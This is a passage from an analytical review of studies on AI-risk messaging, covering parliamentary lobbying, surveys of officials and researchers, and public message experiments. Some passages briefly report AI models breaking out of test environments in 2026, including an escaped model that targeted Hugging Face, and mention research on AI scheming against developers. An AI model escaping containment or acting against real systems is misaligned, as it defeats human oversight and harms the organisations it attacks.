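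It is much less clear that the word helped. An earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), advises against simply telling a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction, because an advocate lacks the authority to make the claim alone. García Martínez instead shows lawmakers the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement and its list of signatories, and sometimes hears a remark like "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The briefings also include opinion polls, press articles, comparisons with the safety rules for bridges and medicines, and research on AI systems that scheme against their developers, and any of this material could have persuaded lawmakers to sign.

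The wording of ControlAI's statement also makes it easier to sign than the early critics expected. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a signatory can accept it as true without agreeing with them. The statement describes binding regulation as something the UK has already promised. A parliamentarian could sign because they fear extinction, worry about national security, or want the government to keep its word.

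There was no control group, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed after a briefing that never mentioned extinction. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than those who ignored the invitation. García Martínez also both gave the briefings and judged their success. He recognizes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so he treats signatures and introductions to colleagues as better evidence than compliments. They are, but signing carries little political risk for a backbencher compared with voting against their party.

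Later signatures are especially weak evidence of the message's persuasiveness, because by then parliamentarians were partly persuaded by who had already signed. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and parliamentarians found it easier to join people they trusted.

In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this as a potential conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by May 2026, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians. They also report that about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. A year earlier, García Martínez put the figure at one in three. The rise could reflect a better pitch, a longer list of supporters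 or more alarming news about AI.

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's recruitment was at or near the top of the group for speed, which seems fair given that it had about three staff on the work and no contacts in Parliament. It looks less exceptional among MPs alone. Some 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which makes roughly 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, although it had famous backers and a popular cause. In any case, none of the eight campaigns was about AI. The comparison can show that ControlAI recruits quickly, but not that its framing is the reason.

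Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Although warnings of extinction helped start the discussion, the amendment defines an emergency in terms of dangers that governments already plan for: disruption to infrastructure, damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life.

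ControlAI could run a fairer test without much difficulty by randomly giving half the parliamentarians who accept a meeting its current briefing and the other half one about national security. Both briefings would end with the same request. A test with 160 meetings would detect only a large difference in the share who sign, of about 22 percentage points, but it would be more informative than another 160 meetings without a comparison.

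### The same risk in Washington

Advocates in Washington have had a more mixed experience. In May and June 2023, Akash, a researcher working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, which Akash and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Most staffers had no strong views and were eager to learn, though Akash had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some already worried about something like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films.

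Few of them planned to do anything about it. Many were glad that someone else was working on the problem, and had many other priorities themselves. About 10% of offices were interested in introducing or shaping legislation. Akash could name only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help.

Akash mostly talked about "global security risks" in these meetings and included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, so the meetings did not test catastrophic framing. Akash later regretted not emphasizing loss of control more. Staffers often asked for draft legislation, and Akash came to think that staffers take advocates more seriously when the advocates bring some.

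Other advocates have found that talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research gets blank stares from congressional staffers and a quick end to the meeting. This is compatible with ControlAI's results, because the advocates were asking for different things. ControlAI's statement asks for regulation, and García Martínez describes moving on to the case for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. The staffers in Washington may have been rejecting the proposed ban or pause rather than the claim that superintelligence is dangerous. A congressional office also can't deliver a global ban, so the proposal gives it little to do. British parliamentarians have raised the same problem. One interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

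The two countries differ in other ways, and a staffer can't take a public position as freely as a member of the House of Lords. ControlAI has since started briefing in the United States. lgonza and the co-author report meetings there with 18 members of Congress and with staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. If ControlAI asked for the same statement there, the results would help separate the effect of the country from that of the request.

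### What officials thought before anyone briefed them

Surveys can show how much persuading officials need, but not which message would persuade them. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked in the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of estimates ran from 15% to 75%. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology instead described the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

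One in four respondents put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. An advocate briefing people like these may not need to argue at length that loss of control is possible.

They did not rank it as the main threat, however. Some 72% placed misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Respondents also did not always prioritize the dangerous things they believed AI could do. While 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, only 6% put this among their top three threats. Advocates may do well to present loss of control as a national security threat, but these results do not show whether that would be persuasive,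 because respondents rated threats rather than messages.

The respondents also don't represent the average Pentagon official, because more than 93% of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Respondents answered before it became public that AI models had broken out of their test environments in July and August 2026, so their answers might well be different today.

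Local US officials became much more favourable to regulating AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support rose from 56% of 524 officials surveyed in 2022 to 74% of 504 in 2023. The sampling error on this 18-point rise is about 6 points either way, so the rise is unlikely to be noise. It can't be attributed to any one message, because ChatGPT, press coverage and the expert warnings of spring 2023 all came at once. Still, the shift is large compared with the one Lee got from a sentence of expert findings. Events may do more than wording to change officials' minds, in which case the best time to brief officials is soon after an event.

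### Machine-learning researchers

A small pilot study suggests that technical experts need a different approach from politicians. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They sent invitations to a random selection of researchers with papers at three leading conferences. Participants rated how much they liked each piece, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

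Participants preferred technical material by and for machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was "More is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns note that people in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, tend to like both. In their comments, several participants disliked philosophical arguments and the focus on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation.

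Like the Seismic Foundation's ranking of messages, these ratings don't show whether any piece changed minds. One reader of the study pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about existential risk. Researchers might like a gentle introduction without being convinced of the claim that matters most to the advocate.

The design can't isolate the effect of framing either. The pieces differed in author, length, format and argument, and participants could see who had written each one. Everyone went through them in the same order, so an early piece could have coloured reactions to a later one. The set took about three and a half hours, which would have put off researchers with little interest in the subject. Gates also gave the talk that ranked second. With so few participants, small differences in the ranking could easily be chance, such as the gap between the top two pieces'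 average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7.

Nobody seems to have run a larger, randomized test of safety arguments on machine-learning researchers since then. That is a serious gap, because the evidence available to advocates has changed so much. In 2022, advocates had to rely heavily on arguments about future systems, which participants disliked. By 2026, advocates could point to models that had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems.

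Some technical experts now use the loss-of-control framing themselves. In an open letter from the summer of 2026, cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, over 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies warned that AI development could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The letter shows that many people who build AI find such a warning acceptable, but not whether an argument persuaded them or they reached that view by watching the systems they work on.

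## Which AI risk messages does the public find most compelling?

Researchers have tested AI risk messages on the public more often than on legislators or machine-learning researchers. In the most direct comparison of messages so far, Americans found those about jobs and children the most compelling and those about extinction the least. Yet more than 100 British parliamentarians have supported a statement that mentions extinction. The comparison measured only which messages people preferred, and the results of other kinds of tests are more complicated.

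### Jobs first, extinction last

For the Seismic Foundation's ranking of 18 AI risk messages, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked which messages would do most to get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

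| Theme | Overall result | Notable results in subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Strongest among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second | Strong among women and over-65s; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Among the weaker themes | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Among the weaker themes | Did better among people aged 35 to 44 |
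| Existential risk | Last | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so an advocate's choice of wording probably matters less with that theme. Theme generally mattered more than style. For jobs and children, messages that stated the risk did better than ones that appealed to consensus or told a vivid story.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate harms mobilize people better than abstract ones. The order of the themes only partly supports this. Weapons of mass destruction came ahead of inequality and mental health, which are harms people can already see. Messages about such weapons warn of mass death, so they are catastrophic framings too. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the weapons theme's scores. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a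 commentary that opposes alarming messages about AI, describes a British group's test with a similar pattern. Claims about extinction largely failed in that test, while claims about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better. Warnings of extinction may be less persuasive than warnings of other catastrophes.

Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change its average a lot. Mental health did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, in the middle of the range. A differently worded message about extinction might likewise have done better, though extinction scored so low that the improvement would have had to be large.

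The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme ranked worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth among the youngest adults. The scores may not be precise enough to show that the youngest adults really differ from everyone else.

### What a MaxDiff score means

In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is:

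score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. If respondents picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times, its score would be the difference, 600, divided by 3,540, or about +0.17. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero, whether many respondents picked it or few did.

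In each question, respondents choose exactly one message as "most compelling" and one as "least compelling", so the scores of the 18 messages must average about zero. Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. Suppose the jobs messages would each make 12% of readers sign a petition they would otherwise have ignored, and the extinction messages 6%. If people judged this accurately, extinction would come last. It would also come last if the jobs messages won over 1% and the extinction messages put people off signing. An advocate would want to know which of these is true, but can't learn that from the ranking.

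A message's score also depends on the other messages tested. If Trippenbach and colleagues had replaced the messages about jobs and children with six about copyright and electricity use, the same extinction messages might well have scored higher.

The overall order of the themes is fairly secure where the gaps are large, but the finer subgroup results could easily be noise, including fourth place for extinction among 18- to 24-year-olds. In the full sample, chance alone would rarely separate two equally popular themes by more than about 0.02. In a group of 106 people, a tenth of the sample, that margin rises to about 0.06. Both figures treat every answer as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are because each person answered 15 times.

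### When people don't have to choose

Concern about losing control of AI looks much more widespread when people can rate each concern separately. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most Democrats and most Republicans held both views.

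People may rate two concerns equally and still consistently prefer one. If everyone calls both jobs and human control "extremely important" but thinks jobs matter slightly more, a rating question shows a tie, but everyone picks jobs when forced to choose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that voters asked to choose between the two worries leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. This fits both the AP-NORC ratings and the Seismic ranking, and it suggests that many people take loss of control seriously but worry more about jobs.

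People can also want AI under human control without believing that AI might kill everyone. Probably few people would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant, and someone can say it matters while thinking that losing it is very unlikely. The AP-NORC result is reasonable evidence that "keep AI under human control" is a popular demand, but weaker evidence that the public accepts the reasons AI researchers give for it.

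People can also agree with a statement without being mobilized by it. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested several statements on American voters. The ones with the highest net agreement portrayed AI as hostile to working people and as a way to install a rich and powerful elite. Only 32% agreed with a passage by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called developing AI a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Yet inequality was one of the weaker themes in the Seismic ranking. The two results may not conflict, since the wordings differed, but people can also agree that AI serves the rich without considering this the best reason to phone their representative.

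### From a CEO's warning to a real escape

A ranking of single sentences can't show whether extinction would be more convincing later in a longer argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Seismic research to argue against opening with extinction. Engagious based the script for its July and August 2026 dial tests on a similar idea. It expected that audiences would listen to claims about catastrophe only after hearing about problems they already recognized.

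In the version that Engagious recommends, the script begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It then moves to the escaped OpenAI model, whose targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only then does it raise the possibility that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and that AI could become a threat by itself. It ends with six proposals:

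- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- AI companies report worrying incidents
- companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips
- states can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres

In July, CEOs' warnings left conservatives unconvinced. The August script replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face incident, and Engagious reports that men and women of both ideologies found future dangers plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because of the new script's admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood.

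Engagious's most interesting result is that it needed a real example, which it had not expected. Participants who doubted the CEOs may have suspected them of advertising their products, or just disliked them. An account of something that has already happened depends much less on trust in the speaker. The lack of a real example may also help explain why extinction did so badly in the Seismic test, since respondents ranked the risk in October 2025, before there was an incident like this to cite. Nobody seems to have repeated the ranking since.

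However, the dial tests provide little evidence about the order of topics. Engagious chose the order in advance and does not report trying another, so starting with the escaped model might have worked just as well. The groups were also small for a survey, and Engagious does not report their size. If each of the four groups had ten people, a round would have 40 participants, and a change between rounds in the share who found catastrophe plausible would have a margin of error of about 22 points. A visible shift could still be real, but nobody could reliably estimate its size. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds.

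Conservatives and liberals also had different doubts about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals accepted the measures but thought companies would flout them or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Engagious also played participants an optimistic script about AI, and they did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. They also didn't think AI would solve its own energy problem or give children an "infinitely patient tutor". Including the optimistic script makes the test a little more realistic than playing people only one side. But Engagious describes many of the optimistic arguments as weak, and the ones it lists don't include the need to stay ahead of China, which politicians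 often cite.

### Echoes, amplifiers and biased data

FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies how to communicate about social issues, has run the largest set of experiments on messages about a present harm of AI. It recruited 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Unlike the Seismic ranking and the dial tests, these experiments had control groups, which read nothing. The other participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on a short message about AI bias, so the experiments can't show how well messages about jobs, children or extinction would have worked.

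The first wave tested two definitions and two metaphors. Both definitions described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness. One metaphor compared AI to an amplifier that turns up society's biases, and the other to a machine that shreds data and tapes it back together. The second wave tested arguments and values, including government responsibility, fairness, rights and justice. The third tested metaphors again, adding an "echo" of society's biases and data "mining", along with messages about a system rigged by the rich or by corporations.

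FrameWorks published these effects in support of its recommendations:

| Message | Belief | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% in both |
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +3% to +7% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4% and −6% |
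| AI echoes social bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | +2% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +4% |

These changes are small, and several did not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The echo metaphor reached it only when the message tied the metaphor to power. Each message went to only about 225 people. FrameWorks tested 32 messages across the three waves and asked at least five sets of questions in each wave, which makes at least 160 comparisons with the control groups. About eight of those would be significant by chance alone, and FrameWorks does not describe any correction for this.

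The published effects all concern how people understand AI and its biases. In every wave, FrameWorks also asked about support for policies, including independent audits of training data and a new federal regulator. It lists no effects on that support, and no effects of the appeals to fairness, rights or justice on any outcome. Messages that shifted beliefs about bias may not have changed policy support enough to detect. The experiments are much better evidence that these metaphors help explain bias than that they build support for a law.

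FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends both the echo and the amplifier to advocates. It advises against presenting bias as a rare accident or blaming individual programmers for it.

Some of this advice could make life harder for people who warn about loss of control. FrameWorks treats "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, and two of its messages were meant to correct it by stressing that AI doesn't work without the people who design, test and use it. Someone who accepts this may find it harder to believe that a model could break out of a test environment and attack other companies. People can build a system and still lose control of it, but a public that hears both kinds of message may not make that distinction, so it would be worth testing them together.

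### Racing China

The idea that the United States is in an AI race with China appeals to both parties in Congress, as Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. Republicans have used it to argue for less regulation, faster permits and more coal power, and Democrats to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, worried that the phrase was becoming so common that people repeated it without having a strategy.

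Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry is about China in general rather than AI.

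RAND concludes that the public's view broadly matches the White House's, but that seems too strong because RAND's respondents did not have to weigh leadership against anything else. In the AP-NORC poll, competing with China was the least popular of the six priorities that the Associated Press describes. Slightly fewer than half of adults considered it extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for human control and for protecting workers. Most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

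The appeal of the AI race also varies a lot between groups. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Overall, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. Race framing is therefore a weak starting point with a young, left-leaning audience, even if it works on members of Congress.

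Opponents of regulation usually cite the AI race as a reason to avoid strict rules, but the public seems to disagree. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that in an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were more divided, but more of them supported than opposed regulation on those terms. Gallup likewise found that most Americans would keep safety and security rules even if development slowed, although 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

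These answers came from people facing an abstract trade-off in a survey. Voters might choose differently after watching months of advertisements about Chinese AI, or after learning which rules are being proposed. To measure the effect of the China argument, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about stricter rules without mentioning China and compare the two halves.

An older experiment, published by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closer to testing race framing as a message. They told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official. Another read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a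 quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. The control group read only the introduction.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI. It did not significantly raise support for cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China changed neither answer.

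Even the control group had just read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only whether more talk of racing adds anything. It apparently didn't, but this doesn't show that race framing is ineffective. The gap between the Musk and Hawking versions is also hard to interpret, because the quotations differed as well as the messengers, and each version had only about 500 readers (GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a total sample of 2,000). Musk is a much more political figure now than he was then, so his quotation might not have the same effect today.

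Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Among people who read the warning with Musk's quotation, the correlation was −0.12, so they were slightly more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. GovAI suggests that messages about the dangers of a race need to explain this trade-off, because people who don't see it can support both.

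Race framing looks riskiest for safety advocates when the question is whether to build something dangerous. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that another country was already working on them, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. An advocate who tells the public that China is racing ahead may persuade people both that AI is dangerous and that America needs more of it.

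## Do warnings about AI catastrophe change what the public believes?

Reading about AI catastrophe made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing one, but did not consistently make them less worried about the harms AI causes today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports these results from experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. Americans ranked extinction last in a separate comparison of messages about AI, but that ranking had no control group, so it does not show whether the messages changed beliefs.

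### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each sample was balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

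Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed what AI would cause with what it could cause. In the second study they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

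These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. The p-values include a correction for testing many hypotheses, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
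| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and the rest not moving. That is a small but real change for half a page of reading. The effect looks smaller on the ten-point version of the same question, where 0.31 is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6 or 7% on the five-point version.

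The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its margins of error, calculated from its p-values, largely rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate risks. Still, the two studies' estimates for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. This may be because half of the second sample was British, or because its participants rated only one statement about each kind of risk instead of all of them.

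In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is odd, since it is hard to see how biased decisions could matter as much as the end of humanity. Some participants may have given everything a high score or not taken the question literally.

### The distraction argument

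Hoes and Gilardi tested a complaint that critics had made loudly in 2023. An editorial in *Nature* that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint rests on the assumption that attention is limited, so a person who worries about rogue superintelligence will worry less about a biased hiring algorithm.

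This now looks wrong as a claim about individual readers, or at least the effect is too small for these experiments to find. If anything, the catastrophe headlines in the first study also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Someone who reads that AI could cause a catastrophe may conclude that it is dangerous in general.

Most of the critics, though, were talking about more than individual readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. The paper questions the first step because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. It takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives resist regulation while recommending that companies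 regulate themselves.

Survey experiments can't settle whether attention to long-term AI risks distracts institutions from present ones. A minister with one slot in the legislative timetable, or a foundation with one budget, may face a trade-off that survey participants don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

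The ratings also leave salience mostly untested. Participants could raise their score for extinction without lowering their score for anything else, whereas a voter choosing between candidates has to prioritize some issues over others. Hoes and Gilardi included some rankings, a question about other social issues and a petition in their earlier studies, but the published test of distraction relies on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Participants also read the headlines only once, in one sitting, so the results don't establish what a year of such headlines would do.

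### Asking people twice

Some researchers skip the control group, question people before and after a message, and treat the change as its effect. Alexia Georgiadis's early tests of news items about AI extinction used this design, as did a follow-up with more items. More recently, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the same design to survey 89 people at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

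A rise of 20 points is far more than headlines are likely to produce, and some of it is probably real, since an evening with a speaker is a stronger intervention than five headlines. But the design tends to exaggerate the effect. People who give a number, listen to an hour of argument for a higher one, and then answer the same question again can guess which answer the organisers want, and some will give it. Others will revise their answer because the first question got them thinking, which might have happened without the talk.

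A comparison group would remove part of the problem. Suppose similar people heard a talk about astronomy, answered the same questions before and after it, and raised their estimates by 5 points. The best estimate of the AI talk's effect would then be 15 points. Some of that would still be politeness, because only the people at the AI talk would have heard a speaker they could agree with about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could also guess the purpose of the headlines, but they answered only once, so they had no earlier answer to revise.

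The Harvard paper argues that attendees really changed their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. This is some evidence, but attendees who wanted to please the organisers would probably have raised both answers too. Attendees who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more, which is consistent with learning, although those familiar with it may have started with higher estimates and had less room to raise them. People who spend an evening at a talk about AI risk are also not typical of the public. Half of them put the probability of catastrophe at 50% or more before the talk.

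### Months later, and with a petition

Persuasion usually fades, and researchers who question people only once can't measure how fast. The best recent measurement comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose experiments covered topics other than AI risk. Conversations with an AI system shifted people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, and conversations with human persuaders shifted them by 7.3. Five to ten months later, the effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4 points, and the 0.4-point effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

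If Hoes and Gilardi's effect of 0.28 faded as much as the effect of the AI conversations, of which about 14% remained, only 0.04 would be left, too little to detect in any affordable survey. But campaigns can repeat their warnings, and AI is regularly in the news anyway. A follow-up survey alone wouldn't show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up or people grow used to the warnings.

A British trial from March 2026 comes closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

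This is the strongest evidence so far that warning about extinction is a poor way to mobilise people. The test used a different method in a different country from the Seismic Foundation's ranking, and extinction finished last in both. The two agree less on jobs, which came first in the American ranking, but that ranking included no environmental messages.

The score of 14 is probably relative to the winning harm, which scored exactly 100, so it probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Like the Seismic ranking, a relative score can't show whether the extinction message did better than no message at all. The petition figure covers people who read about every harm, so it can't be used to judge the effect of the extinction message alone.

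Social Change Lab planned eight experimental groups in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the difference between two groups' petition rates would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That would be enough to tell a very good message from a very bad one, but messages in between would be hard to tell apart.

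### How many people fear extinction?

Surveys show that more Americans connect AI with human extinction now than four years ago. Unlike experiments, which measure how a message affects people who have to read it, surveys measure what people believe after everything else they have read.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans since December 2022 to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they mention only "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With about 300 people in each survey, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%.

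The open question is useful because it doesn't suggest AI to respondents. But it measures how AI ranks against other threats. If people stopped thinking about pandemics as Covid receded, AI could enter their top three without anyone fearing it more than before. The Observatory calls the method rough, notes that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own.

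Polls that mention AI and extinction together get much higher figures, which depend heavily on the wording. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a March 2026 survey that asked about "a technology" ending the human race. A few months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey that asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction because of AI was likely. Two polls followed in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers one that Public First ran for Politico with 2,064 adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

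| Source | When | What people were asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | Latest survey | To list three possible causes of extinction | 24% listed AI |
| YouGov | March 2026 | How concerned they were that a technology would end the human race | 41% very or somewhat |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | How great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
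| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |

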